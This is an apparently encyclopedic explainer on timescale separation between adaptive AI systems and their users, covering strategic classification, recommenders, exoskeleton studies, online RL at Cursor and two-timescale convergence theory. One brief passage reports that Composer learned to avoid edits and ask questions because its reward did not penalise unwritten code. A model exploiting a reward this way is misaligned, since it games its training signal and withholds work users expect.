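# Timescale separation between adaptive AI systems and the people adapting to them

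## What does it mean for an AI system to change slowly relative to its users?

Many AI systems learn from their users, while those users learn how to get what they want from the system. Timescale separation means that one side adjusts much faster than the other. Designers and theorists often assume this separation, usually without saying so, because it lets them treat one side as fixed while they study the other.

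Email spam is a simple example of the loop. A mail provider trains a filter on examples of spam and legitimate mail, and spammers rewrite whatever the filter catches. Suppose the spammers revise their messages once a week and the provider retrains the filter once a month. The spammers face the same filter for about four revisions in a row, so it makes sense for them to find wording that gets past the current filter. If the provider instead retrains every two hours, wording that works on Monday morning may fail by Monday afternoon, because the filter has been retrained on Monday's spam. A spammer who counts clicks over a whole week then does better to choose wording that the filter will let through after it has reacted to the new messages. The sensible strategy therefore depends on how often the provider retrains, even when the algorithm and the spammers' motives stay the same. *Who Leads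 and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) is the source of this example, though its slow filter stays in place for many months.

### Two learners and a speed ratio

"System" here means the adaptive AI, such as a spam filter, a recommender that ranks videos, a classifier that sorts loan applications or an assistant that runs on a large language model. In a neural interface, it is the decoder, the algorithm that turns muscle or brain signals into commands for a device. "Users" means the people who adapt to the system, including unwanted ones such as spammers. In co-adaptation, users and the system adjust to each other at the same time.

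*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) models an AI system and its users as a coupled dynamical system. Each side has an internal state, a rule for updating that state from the other side's output, and a rule for producing its own output. In the paper's toy example, a viewer's attention span at each step becomes half its previous value plus the quality of the latest video, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. The recommender receives only the watch time, which it uses to update its estimate of the viewer's interests. Watch time alone is not enough to determine whether a drop came from a worse video or a shorter attention span.

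A learner's timescale is the time it needs to complete most of its adjustment to a change. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, offer a convenient formula for users who react gradually to a new model:

new data = (1 − δ) × old data + δ × full response

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, people finish reacting within a single round. At δ = 0.5, an eighth of the gap remains after three rounds if the model stays the same. At δ = 0.1, people need about 22 rounds to close 90% of the gap.

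The speed ratio R is the users' rate of adaptation divided by the system's. If spammers need one weekly revision to catch up, retraining the filter monthly gives an R of about 4, and retraining it every two hours gives 1/84. But an update is not always a complete adjustment. If spammers need four weekly attempts to find wording that works, their timescale is a month, and their R against the monthly filter is about 1. Some papers use the inverse ratio. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) uses r for the speed of lending institutions relative to loan applicants, so r = 2 corresponds to R = 1/2.

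When R is much larger than 1, the system is slow. Users finish adjusting before it changes appreciably, so to them it is quasi-static, meaning it changes slowly enough to be treated as fixed. When R is far below 1, the system is fast, and it can treat the users' behavior as quasi-static. When R is near 1, neither can treat the other as fixed, because each is adjusting to behavior that its own adjustments are already changing.

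The analysis is far easier when one side, either the AI system or its users, adapts much more slowly than the other. One can hold the slow learner fixed and work out where the fast one settles, for each position the slow learner might take. One can then replace the fast learner with its settled response and track only the slow one. Convergence theorems give how large the difference in speed must be for this to work.

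### Slow is different from infrequent

A slow system changes little per unit of time. Infrequent updates don't guarantee this, because each update may change the system a lot. Operators can easily mistake an infrequently updated system for a slow one, or the reverse.

A provider might change two spam filters by the same total amount over a 30-day month, replacing the first all at once on the first of the month and adjusting the second every hour by 1/720 of that amount. Spammers who revise their tricks weekly see no change in the first filter for weeks, and then many of their tricks may stop working overnight. The second filter changes every hour, but by less than a quarter of the monthly total in any one week. The quasi-static assumption is therefore exact for the first filter between updates but badly wrong on the day of an update, while for the second filter it is roughly right all the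 time.

Researchers measure speed both by how often a party updates and by how large its steps are. Zrnic and colleagues count updates. In each epoch, the period between two moves of the slower party, the faster party moves a fixed number of times. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) varies step size instead. In its first experiment, a person moves a mouse or finger to shrink a bar on a screen while a machine adjusts a hidden action by gradient descent, taking repeated steps that reduce its own cost. A "fast" machine in this experiment takes bigger steps, so a finding about its speed may not also hold for a machine that updates more often.

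An institution may also choose to update a system infrequently. Brown and colleagues describe a strategy of delayed retraining, in which an institution keeps deploying the same classifier until people's behavior has settled before refitting it. This strategy does not limit the size of each change.

### Best responses and equilibria

Researchers borrow three terms from game theory to describe where the two learners may end up. A best response is the action that is best for one side given what the other is doing. If the last bus leaves at 11:00 and the stop is ten minutes away, leaving the party at 10:45 is a best response to the timetable.

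A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither party gains by changing alone. If two people meet in a narrow corridor and both keep to their right, they are at a Nash equilibrium, because either would cause a collision by switching sides alone. Both keeping left is also a Nash equilibrium.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when a leader chooses by anticipating the follower's best response. For example, if one child cuts a cake and a second child chooses a piece first, the second will take the bigger piece, so the first cuts as evenly as possible.

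To lead in this sense, one side only has to commit to an action and leave it in place while the other side responds. It needs no authority over the follower, and a slow learner does this by default. Relative speed therefore affects the outcome as well as how convenient the analysis is. This is why Zrnic and colleagues argue that a spam filter that adapts fast enough makes the spammers the leaders.

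### Two opposite assumptions

Most work on the loop has simplified it by taking one learner out of play, and different fields have taken out different learners.

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects alter their data to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that a pupil's success at school correlates with the number of books at home. If a school used this fact in admissions, parents would soon buy an attic full of unread books. In the paper's formal game, Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who knows the classifier, may change his data at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he will bear any cost under 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Jury's score depends on whether her classifier's output on the altered data is correct for the original data.

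This game does not model time. Jury's score already includes Contestant's full best response, and Zrnic and colleagues point out that such models implicitly treat the response as instantaneous. Couto and colleagues add that in most earlier studies, an institution deploys an algorithm once and users respond once.

Performative prediction is a wider framework with the same feature. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that charges more interest to a borrower it considers risky makes default more likely. They center their analysis on a distribution map, which assigns to each model the data that people produce once that model is in use. The same model must therefore yield the same data whenever the operator deploys it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative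 Prediction*, call the map stateless because it doesn't depend on earlier models. In the terms used above, people always finish reacting before anyone collects the data, and R is infinite.

In this framework, retraining means refitting a deployed model to data that people produced while it, or an earlier version, was in use. A stable point is a model that is still the best fit to the data people produce after reacting to it.

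Perdomo and colleagues illustrate both with a biased coin. In their example, a model predicts a probability of one half plus or minus some shift, with the sign given by a known feature of each case. The true shift is 0.2 plus a tenth of the predicted shift. Before any model is in use, the best fit is 0.2. Deploying that model raises the true shift to 0.22. Retraining on the new data gives a model with a shift of 0.22, which raises the true shift to 0.222, and further retraining converges to 0.2222, the stable point. An operator who anticipated the reaction, as a Stackelberg leader does, would choose 0.25. That model slightly overstates the shift, but its average error is a little lower than at the stable point because it pushes outcomes further from even odds, which makes them easier to predict.

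The assumption that people react instantly to a system is more reasonable in some cases than in others. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers leaving a concert, who can all follow a navigation service onto the same side road and jam it within minutes. Loan applicants who change their payment patterns to get a better result from a credit model need much longer. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) drops the assumption for this kind of reason, as Brown and colleagues did earlier, and lets the data depend on the population's earlier state as well as on the current model.

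Classical recommender systems rest on the reverse assumption, that users' preferences stay fixed and only the system learns, so R is effectively zero. Matrix factorization, one of the most popular methods, starts from a mostly blank table of the ratings that every user would give to every item and fills in the blanks from the known ratings. This makes sense only if the ratings users would give don't change. Contextual bandits, which learn from the feedback on each recommendation, likewise model a rating as a noisy function of a fixed list of numbers that represents the user's preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) describes both cases and argues that the assumption is strong and often fails.

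The assumption is common but not universal. Lankireddy and colleagues list exceptions, including a version of matrix factorization in which ratings depend on time and models that track what a user wants within a single session. But a model can allow for change in users without accounting for its own part in causing it. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which users' choices become training data for recommenders, which then influence users' next choices. So a recommender that fits this data well may be fitting tastes it helped to form.

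The two assumptions would contradict each other if they applied to the same quantity, but they usually concern different parts of a person. An applicant can rewrite a form in an afternoon, but we don't expect a taste for jazz to change as easily. Preference drift is change in what users want, as distinct from change in what they do or in what the system has inferred about them. A viewer who skips a video to keep similar ones out of her feed has changed her behavior, and perhaps the system's estimate of her, but not her tastes.

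### Layers of adaptation

Both learners therefore have several parts that change at different speeds. Within a session, people reword requests and choose new tasks. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, imagines someone who asks a language model for a routine email to reschedule a meeting. If the draft is excellent, the person may next ask for something harder, such as a message that raises a concern about the team's direction. Over longer periods, people gain skills, such as knowing which requests work, and form habits, such as accepting answers without checking them. Their tastes may also change.

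A modern assistant has layers that change at different speeds. The context, which is the text of the current conversation, changes fastest because it grows with every turn. A personal profile, which stores the user's history and preferences, changes more slowly. The weights, the numerical parameters set by training, change only when the developer trains the model again. A product release may replace the model, the interface and the rules of use at once. Adaptation in one layer is not evidence of adaptation in another. For assistants that offer help unasked, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) distinguishes writing a new event into memory from updating the policy for when to step in.

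Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, describe adaptation over three timescales in an imagined factory aisle that workers share with robots. Within a shift, the robots widen their clearance around a technician who cuts corners. Across shifts, they learn a better pace from a worker who keeps waving them aside. Over months, the workers learn where the robots give way, and come to depend on this. The scheme separates a fast loop for interaction from a slow loop for adaptation, but the slow loop includes both the workers' learning and the system's updates, which may happen at similar speeds. Researchers have rarely observed the slow loop directly. Only eleven of the 50 works in the review followed an interaction beyond a single episode.

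One product can therefore fall into all three regimes, depending on which layer of the system is compared with which layer of the person. Suppose a developer leaves an assistant's weights alone for months but updates each user's profile after every conversation. If a user becomes good at prompting within a week, the weights are slow relative to that skill, and R is large. The user's wording and the conversation's context both change at every turn, so R for that pair is near 1. If the user's tastes take years to shift, the profile changes much faster than the tastes do, and R is tiny.

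Even a single pairing may not have a single R, because users can receive information at different rates. In one of Brown and colleagues' models, the population consists of several groups that differ in this way. The first group responds to the current classifier, the second to the previous one, and the third to the one before that. If a bank retrained its classifier every round, some applicants would be up to date, while others would still be tailoring their applications to criteria the bank had already dropped.

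## How fast do people and deployed systems change?

Estimating R means dividing the timescale of one layer of the system by the timescale of one human process. Experimenters have measured several of the human timescales. The system timescales come mostly from the companies that run the systems, which tend to publish the interval between updates rather than the time a full adjustment takes.

### Learning to walk with an exoskeleton

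An exoskeleton is a motorized frame that helps the wearer move. In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) trained 15 novices to walk on a treadmill with an exoskeleton on each ankle, for 72 minutes a day over five days. They measured how much energy each person used and repeatedly tested the same fixed pattern of assistance, so any improvement on that pattern had to come from the person.

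Energy cost fell along an exponential curve:

energy cost = a + a₀ × e^(−ωt)

Here t is minutes of assisted walking, a is the level at which energy use settles, a₀ is the initial excess above that level, and ω sets the speed of learning. Poggensee and Collins counted people as experts once the curve came within 5% of a. For the 15 participants together, this took 109 minutes. On the first day, the fixed pattern reduced energy use by 10% compared with walking with the motors giving no assistance. After training, the reduction was 31% in the most successful group, and 39% with a pattern customized to each walker.

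How long people took to learn depended on how the device behaved. One group trained only with the fixed pattern and took 218 minutes. Another took 131 minutes with a device that varied its assistance widely at first and then narrowed its search. A third group, whose device restarted its search every day, leveled off after 81 minutes, but at a saving of only 17.5%, so its members seem to have stopped improving without becoming experts.

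Earlier studies had estimated the learning time at 18 to 90 minutes. Poggensee and Collins suspect that some of those experiments ended too soon, because a curve fitted to a short experiment tends to level off too early. Short studies can therefore overestimate how fast users learn, which inflates R.

The 109 minutes also count only time spent practicing. Someone who wore the device for 20 minutes a day would need five or six days, and someone who wore it for 20 minutes a week would need more than five weeks. A system that learns from many users keeps changing while any one of them is away, so its occasional users have a lower R than its regular ones, even if everyone learns equally well from a minute of practice.

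The device was also learning in this experiment, so this is one of the few cases with measured times for both the person and the device in the same loop. An algorithm tried a batch of assistance patterns, ranked them by how much energy the walker used, and chose the next batch from the ranking. Each cycle took 18 minutes. The timing of the strongest push settled after two cycles, or 36 minutes. Dividing that by the 131 minutes this group needed gives an R of about 0.3.

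The push was still getting stronger when the experiment ended after 20 cycles. Extrapolating from the fitted curve suggests that it would have settled after about 106 cycles, or 1,908 minutes, which gives an R of about 15. The lower end of the researchers' interquartile range, 28 cycles, gives an R of about 4. Poggensee and Collins also suspect that the strength rose slowly because the walkers needed a long time to get used to stronger pushes. If so, the algorithm was keeping pace with a slower human process, and the true separation is smaller than these values of R imply.

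### Attention to advertisements and habits

People who see many poor ads become less likely to click on any ad, an effect known as ads blindness. Good ads have the opposite effect, known as ads sightedness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google measured both effects on the company's search page.

To measure the slow effect, the researchers compared two groups that both saw the new version of the ads on the same day. One group had seen it throughout the experiment. The other was a new random sample each day, taken from people who otherwise saw the old version. Since both groups were looking at the same version, any difference in clicking came from what they had seen before. An ordinary experiment would show the new version to one group and the old version to another for months. The difference between those groups would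 also include the immediate effect of the new version, which varied with the season and with other updates to the service, often by more than the slow effect.

For ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, users' average willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, and a single learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. The studies usually ran for about three months, but this is only a rough guide to the users' timescale because it is the length of the treatment, not the fitted rate. The fitted rate also describes the average user, and some people may have changed within days and others hardly at all.

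The same team reports that Google acted on the results by cutting the number of ads on its mobile pages by about 50% over two years. Dividing two years by three months gives an R of about 8. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to drove the change in users. Google could therefore predict a slow human response from quick measurements, without waiting three months for every proposed change.

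The comparison becomes less reliable when the system also learns from each person's history. Suppose a film service starts to label award winners. People who have seen the labels for months may watch more films because they have learned to trust them, or because the recommender has learned which award winners they like. For people who see the labels for a single day, neither has happened. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by adding a group that sees the labels for months while the recommender's profile of each member stays frozen.

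Habits form over a similar period. *Time to Form a Habit* (2024), a systematic review by Ben Singh and colleagues, covered studies that asked people how automatic a health-related behavior had become. In an article for ScienceAlert, the reviewers put the time to automaticity at 59 to 154 days. That range is wide partly because it includes both medians and means, and a minority of slow cases raised the means. Gizmodo reported medians of 59 to 66 days and means of 106 to 154. Individual times ranged from four to 335 days.

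These figures rest on little evidence. Silicon Canals points out that only four of the review's 20 studies measured how long a habit took to form. Flossing and exercise may also be poor guides to how quickly people get into the habit of accepting a chatbot's answers without checking them, because they can do that dozens of times a day. About two months is reasonable only as a starting estimate for such habits.

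### Recommenders that update within minutes

Some recommenders change much faster than this. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built a system called Monolith to train its recommendation models continuously on a live stream of clicks and other actions (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022, *Monolith*). The models contain embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent one user, video or other item, and dense weights, which are the shared parameters of the neural network that turns embeddings into predictions. Every minute or so, Monolith copies the embeddings that have just changed to the service that users see. It copies the dense weights once a day, when traffic is low.

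Each small batch of data affects only a few embeddings, so an embedding can move quickly after its user does something. The dense weights move much more slowly, and the engineers saw no obvious loss from using a version up to a day old. Some feedback is slow whatever the update schedule, because a person may buy a product days after seeing it and the system cannot learn from the purchase before then.

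Liu and colleagues tested the value of fast updates in two ways. Both tests measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above one that the user ignored. They first simulated live training on a week of public advertising data. A model trained once on the first five days scored about 79.4% on the last two. Updating it every five hours raised the score to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78% and every half hour to 79.80%. Moving from hourly to half-hourly updates therefore added only 0.02 percentage points in this test, though Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible.

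The live test showed a far larger effect. On each of seven days, continuous training gave one of ByteDance's advertising models an AUC 14% to 18% higher than batch training, in which the model learns from stored data. Liu and colleagues don't state how often the batch model received new parameters, so we can't tell how much of the gain required updates every minute. All these figures come from ByteDance itself and describe a 2022 design. The company may have changed the intervals since.

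Even knowing exactly how often a system updates would not be enough to determine its timescale, because algorithms differ in how much they change when they receive the same data. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026) showed this in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, using two years of five-star book reviews. They created a sudden change by giving new identities to half the books in the second year. They trained each algorithm once on the first year alone and once on both years, then compared how often each version's top 20 suggestions for the second year included a book the user had chosen.

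Retraining raised this share by 0.28 for two algorithms that compress users and books into embeddings, but by only 0.18 for an algorithm that looks up users with similar histories. If a company retrained all three every night, they would still adapt at different speeds. The result is preliminary because it comes from one dataset and an artificial change.

### Language models trained on live use

The company behind the code editor Cursor keeps training some of its language models on data from live use after release. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and in September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains Tab by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward.

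In a simplified version of their scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when it estimates a lower chance. The method requires data from the current version of the model, which gives the developers a technical reason to shorten the cycle of release and retraining. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took them 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted its suggestions 28% more often.

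In March 2026 the company extended the approach to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects users' reactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights and checks the result on test suites before release. In a live comparison, the new training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to survive in the user's code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These changes are modest, and the developers do not report how many five-hour cycles produced them.

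Small updates can still add up when they push in the same direction. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it earned no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses that contained edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

The five-hour cycle may also lengthen. Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour, but the developers expect future models to work alone for hours before anyone looks at the result. By 2026, agents of this kind already generated the vast majority of Cursor's revenue, according to a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026).

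Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain note that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid ratings and release a named model every few months. Cursor also releases named models every few months. Its March 2026 results were for Composer 1.5, and by May 19 it had released Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that the developers had worked on the model's communication style as well as its abilities, so users faced a change in both at once. Users don't all move to a new release on the same day. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) compares Composer 2.5 with both Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, successive versions of an Anthropic model that were in use at the same time.

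### Putting the two sides together

The table combines these figures. For Monolith and Composer, the system time starts from the update interval, so R is a minimum that assumes one update completes the adjustment. The upper figure for Monolith's embeddings assumes they take a full day to adjust.

| Human process | System process | Approximate R | Separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use an exoskeleton: 131 minutes (measured) | Timing of its push: 36 minutes (measured) | 0.3 | No |
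| Learning to use an exoskeleton: 131 minutes (measured) | Strength of its push: 500 to 1,900 minutes (extrapolated) | 4 to 15 | Partly, system slow |
| Change in attention to ads: about 3 months (measured by the operator) | Halving of Google's mobile ads: 2 years (operator-reported) | 8 | Yes, system slow |
| Change in attention to ads: about 3 months (measured by the operator) | Monolith's embeddings: 1 minute (operator-reported) to 1 day (assumed) | 1/130,000 to 1/90 | Yes, system fast |
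| Shift in momentary interest: minutes (assumed by the operator) | Monolith's embeddings: minutes (operator-reported) | About 1 | No |
| Forming a habit: about 60 days (measured by questionnaire) | New Composer versions: 5 hours (operator-reported) | At least 1/290 | Probably, system fast |
| Forming a habit: 59 to 154 days (measured by questionnaire) | Named model releases: about 3 months (operator-reported) | 0.6 to 1.5 | No |

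Only the rows for the exoskeleton and Google's mobile ads give times for both the people and the system in the same setting. The other rows combine people from one setting with a system from another, so they indicate only orders of magnitude. That is enough to show that Monolith's embeddings adjust faster than users' attention to ads, since even an embedding that took a whole day to adjust would be about 90 times as fast as the users.

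The same embeddings are not separated in timescale from what a person feels like watching at a given moment. Liu and colleagues justify Monolith's speed by saying that a user's interests can change from one minute to the next. They did not measure this, but if they are right, the recommender is tracking interests that change as fast as it does, and each new video may change them again.

The Composer row depends on how many versions the model needs to complete a typical adjustment, which its developers have not published. If it needs 29, its timescale is six days and R is about 0.1, so the system still changes clearly faster than the habit. If it needs 290, its timescale is two months and the separation disappears.

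Named releases are harder to classify. They are infrequent, but the interval between them is only about as long as a person takes to form a habit. If a new model came out every three months, a person who took 60 days to form a habit around one version would have about a month to benefit from it before the next version arrived.

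## What does the mathematics guarantee when one side is much faster?

Two-timescale stochastic approximation provides a rigorous basis for the shortcut of replacing the fast learner with its settled response. Stochastic approximation is the study of procedures that approach an unknown target through repeated small corrections based on noisy observations. *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) extended it to two procedures that run at once and depend on each other. The theory guarantees that both learners converge to a predictable point under certain conditions, only one of which is a large difference in speed.

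The original motive was to speed up computation. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (Karmakar, 2020) describes an algorithm that needs the result of a second, inner algorithm at every step. A programmer could let the inner algorithm finish before each step of the outer one, but it is quicker to run both at once and give the inner one larger steps, so that it stays nearly up to date. The programmer chooses both step sizes, whereas the designer of a system in a loop with people chooses only the system's.

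### The two updates

Let x describe the fast learner and y the slow one. When R is large, x is the users' behavior and y is the system's settings. When R is tiny, the roles are reversed. In each round n, both learners make a correction:

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n) × [h(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

y(n+1) = y(n) + b(n) × [g(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

The functions h and g give the average direction in which each learner moves from the current position. The noise averages to zero regardless of what has happened so far. The step sizes a(n) and b(n) set how far each learner moves.

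Both step sizes shrink over time, but each sequence must still sum to infinity, or a learner might stop short of its target. The squares must have a finite sum so that the noise eventually cancels out. Finally, b(n)/a(n) must go to zero. In one of Karmakar's examples, a(n) = 1/n^(2/3) and b(n) = 1/n, so the ratio is 1/n^(1/3), which falls to a tenth by round 1,000 and a hundredth by round 1,000,000. If the users are the fast side, R therefore grows without limit, which is a stronger assumption than a large but constant R.

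### The reduced equation

Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, sets out the standard argument. While x adjusts, y hardly moves, so x approximately follows the equation dx/dt = h(x, y) with y held constant. Suppose that x then settles at a point λ(y), which depends on y. Over the much longer time that y needs to move, x has always nearly caught up, so one can replace x by λ(y):

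dy/dt = g(λ(y), y)

This is the reduced equation, and it contains only the slow learner. If it settles at y\*, then x(n) and y(n) converge to λ(y\*) and y\* with probability one, provided that four conditions hold:

- Bounded iterates: |x(n)| + |y(n)| stays below some finite limit for all n.
- A unique fast equilibrium: for each fixed y, the equation dx/dt = h(x, y) has exactly one stable resting point, λ(y), and x reaches it from any starting point.
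- Smooth dependence: |λ(y) − λ(y′)| ≤ L × |y − y′| for some constant L, so a small move by the slow learner shifts the resting point only a little.
- A stable reduced equation: dy/dt = g(λ(y), y) leads to the same point y\* from any start.

The functions h and g must also vary smoothly in this sense, and the noise must not grow too fast as x and y grow.

The argument comes from singular perturbation theory, which studies pairs of equations such as dx/dt = h(x, y) and dy/dt = ε × g(x, y), where ε is a small number that makes y the slow learner. In the slow learner's time, τ = εt, the equation for x becomes ε × dx/dτ = h(x, y). Setting ε = 0 turns this differential equation into the algebraic equation h(x, y) = 0, which is why mathematicians call the perturbation singular.

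A small example with invented numbers shows what the reduced equation leaves out. Let x be how heavily spammers disguise their messages, let y be the strictness of the filter, and measure time in weeks:

dx/dt = y − x

dy/dt = ε × (1 + x/2 − y)

The spammers move toward a disguise x that matches the filter's strictness y, and the provider moves toward a strictness of 1 plus half the disguise. R is 1/ε. For a fixed y, the disguise settles at x = y, so λ(y) = y. Substituting this gives the reduced equation dy/dt = ε × (1 − y/2), under which strictness settles at y\* = 2. If strictness starts at 1, the solution is y(t) = 2 − e^(−εt/2).

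Suppose the spammers start with no disguise. With R = 10, the disguise x in the full equations rises from 0 to 1.01 in three weeks, while the strictness y rises only from 1 to 1.09. After that, the disguise stays slightly below the strictness as both climb toward 2. The reduced equation leaves out both the initial three-week rise and the lag. The table compares the two solutions at the moment when the reduced equation gives a strictness of 1.632.

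| R | Weeks elapsed | Strictness in the full equations | Error of the reduced equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.335 | 0.297 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.595 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.628 | 0.004 |

Raising R from 10 to 100 cuts the error by a factor of ten, which is typical. Kuehn (2011) reviews a theorem by Fenichel in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*. The theorem implies that, for small enough ε, the full equations have solutions that stay within a distance of order ε from x = λ(y) and move almost as the reduced equation predicts. It applies only where λ(y) attracts or repels x at a definite rate.

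The final strictness in the example is 2 at every value of R, because the learners stop only where both right-hand sides are zero, and ε doesn't affect where that happens. The timescale separation changes only the path they take to get there. The final strictness would be different if the provider learned to anticipate the spammers' response, because that would change its rule g.

Separation doesn't guarantee that the system settles. If the provider responded to each unit of disguise with 1.2 units of strictness instead of a half, the reduced equation would be dy/dt = ε × (1 + 0.2y), and strictness and disguise would escalate forever, no matter how slow the filter was. But in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Vidyasagar (2026) points to algorithms whose joint equations are unstable when both parts learn at the same speed and stable once ε is small enough. How small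 ε must be depends on the loop.

### When the fast side has several resting points

Suppose people in an office find an AI assistant more useful when their colleagues use it too, perhaps because they share prompts. Let x be the amount of use and y the assistant's quality, each measured from a midpoint, and let use follow the equation

dx/dt = x − x³ + y

When quality, y, is between −0.385 and 0.385, this equation has two stable resting points, one with low use and one with high use. If quality starts at −1 and the developer improves it very slowly, use stays low until y reaches 0.385, where the low resting point disappears and use jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. If quality later declines, use stays high until y falls to −0.385. At y = 0, use can therefore be either −1 or 1, so quality alone does not determine use.

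Greater separation does not prevent the jump. Kuehn defines a "critical transition" using an even simpler equation, ε × dx/dt = −y − x², in which y rises steadily. While y is negative, x follows the resting point √(−y). At y = 0 the resting point vanishes and x shoots away. The more slowly y rises, the more abrupt the jump looks by comparison. *Bifurcation of critical sets and relaxation oscillations in singular fast-slow systems* (2019) describes such jumps as instantaneous on the slow timescale in the limit of perfect separation. If the office's developer also cut investment whenever use was high and restored it whenever use was low, the jumps could repeat indefinitely, a pattern called a relaxation oscillation.

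An operator may get some warning before such a transition. Kuehn lists several signs that researchers have observed beforehand, including slower recovery from small disturbances and larger random fluctuations.

Borkar's 2024 paper covers this situation and also a fast side that never settles. It replaces the single point λ(y) with an invariant distribution, which gives the long-run share of time x spends at each value. If each y has only one such distribution, the theory still gives a reduced equation, with g averaged over the distribution. For example, people who behave differently on weekdays and weekends never settle, but a system that changes over months responds to their average week.

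The average of g can differ from g at the average behavior. If x alternates between 0 and 2 and the slow side reacts to x², its average reaction is 2, while its reaction to the average x would be 1. A designer who summarized users by their average behavior would predict the wrong drift, even if the users adapt much faster than the system.

If there are several invariant distributions, no single reduced equation exists. In the office at y = 0, use can stay at −1, at 1, or at 0, which is unstable, and any mixture of these is also an invariant distribution. If the developer's rule is g = −x, the average of g could be any number from −1 to 1, so the theory gives only a range of possible speeds and directions for y.

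Borkar proves that y still approaches a set of points that it can travel among forever while staying within the permitted range of speeds. This allows permanent cycles as well as rest, so it is far weaker than convergence to y\*. Borkar also explains that the standard argument that noise pushes the fast side toward its most stable resting point, which would narrow the range, fails here because the noise shrinks too fast along with the step sizes. Which resting point the fast side ends up at remains an open question.

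### Proving boundedness

Of the four conditions, mathematicians have had the most trouble with bounded iterates. Borkar's theorems assume that the iterates stay bounded, and other authors have often assumed it too. Three papers from 2026 avoid the assumption in different ways.

*Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the fast and slow variables stay bounded even when the noise has memory, meaning that each observation depends on the one before. The proof first shows that the fast variable can never be much larger than the largest value the slow variable has had so far. It then shows that the slow variable stays bounded, so the fast one does too. The proof requires the equations to pull the variables back when they are very far from equilibrium.

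Vidyasagar uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that tends to fall as the learners approach the solution. With it, he proves that the learners' values stay bounded, even if the observations are somewhat biased or become noisier over time. He notes that the method works poorly when the equations have several solutions, so it would not help with the office example.

A more practical approach is to impose the limit. In *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026) study a slow learner that moves back to the edge of a fixed region whenever an update would take it outside. They also let the slow variable influence the random process that generates the data, which suits a deployed system whose settings affect what its users do next.

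### How quickly the error shrinks

Eventual convergence may take too long to be useful, so researchers also study the error after a finite number of rounds, k. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation Convergence and Finite-Time Performance* (Doan, 2020) proves that the slow learner's mean squared error falls at least as fast as 1/k^(2/3), up to a constant, without requiring h and g to be linear. At that rate, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many at a rate of 1/k, which is normally the best achievable.

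Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, improved the rate to 1/k^a for any a below 1, where the fast step size shrinks like 1/k^a and the slow one like 1/k. The rate is best when a is close to 1, but then the two speeds separate very slowly. With a = 0.99, the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one falls by only 13% over the first million rounds. Chandak also obtained a rate of 1/k when both step sizes shrink like 1/k and their ratio stays fixed below a threshold, so convergence doesn't require the separation to keep growing.

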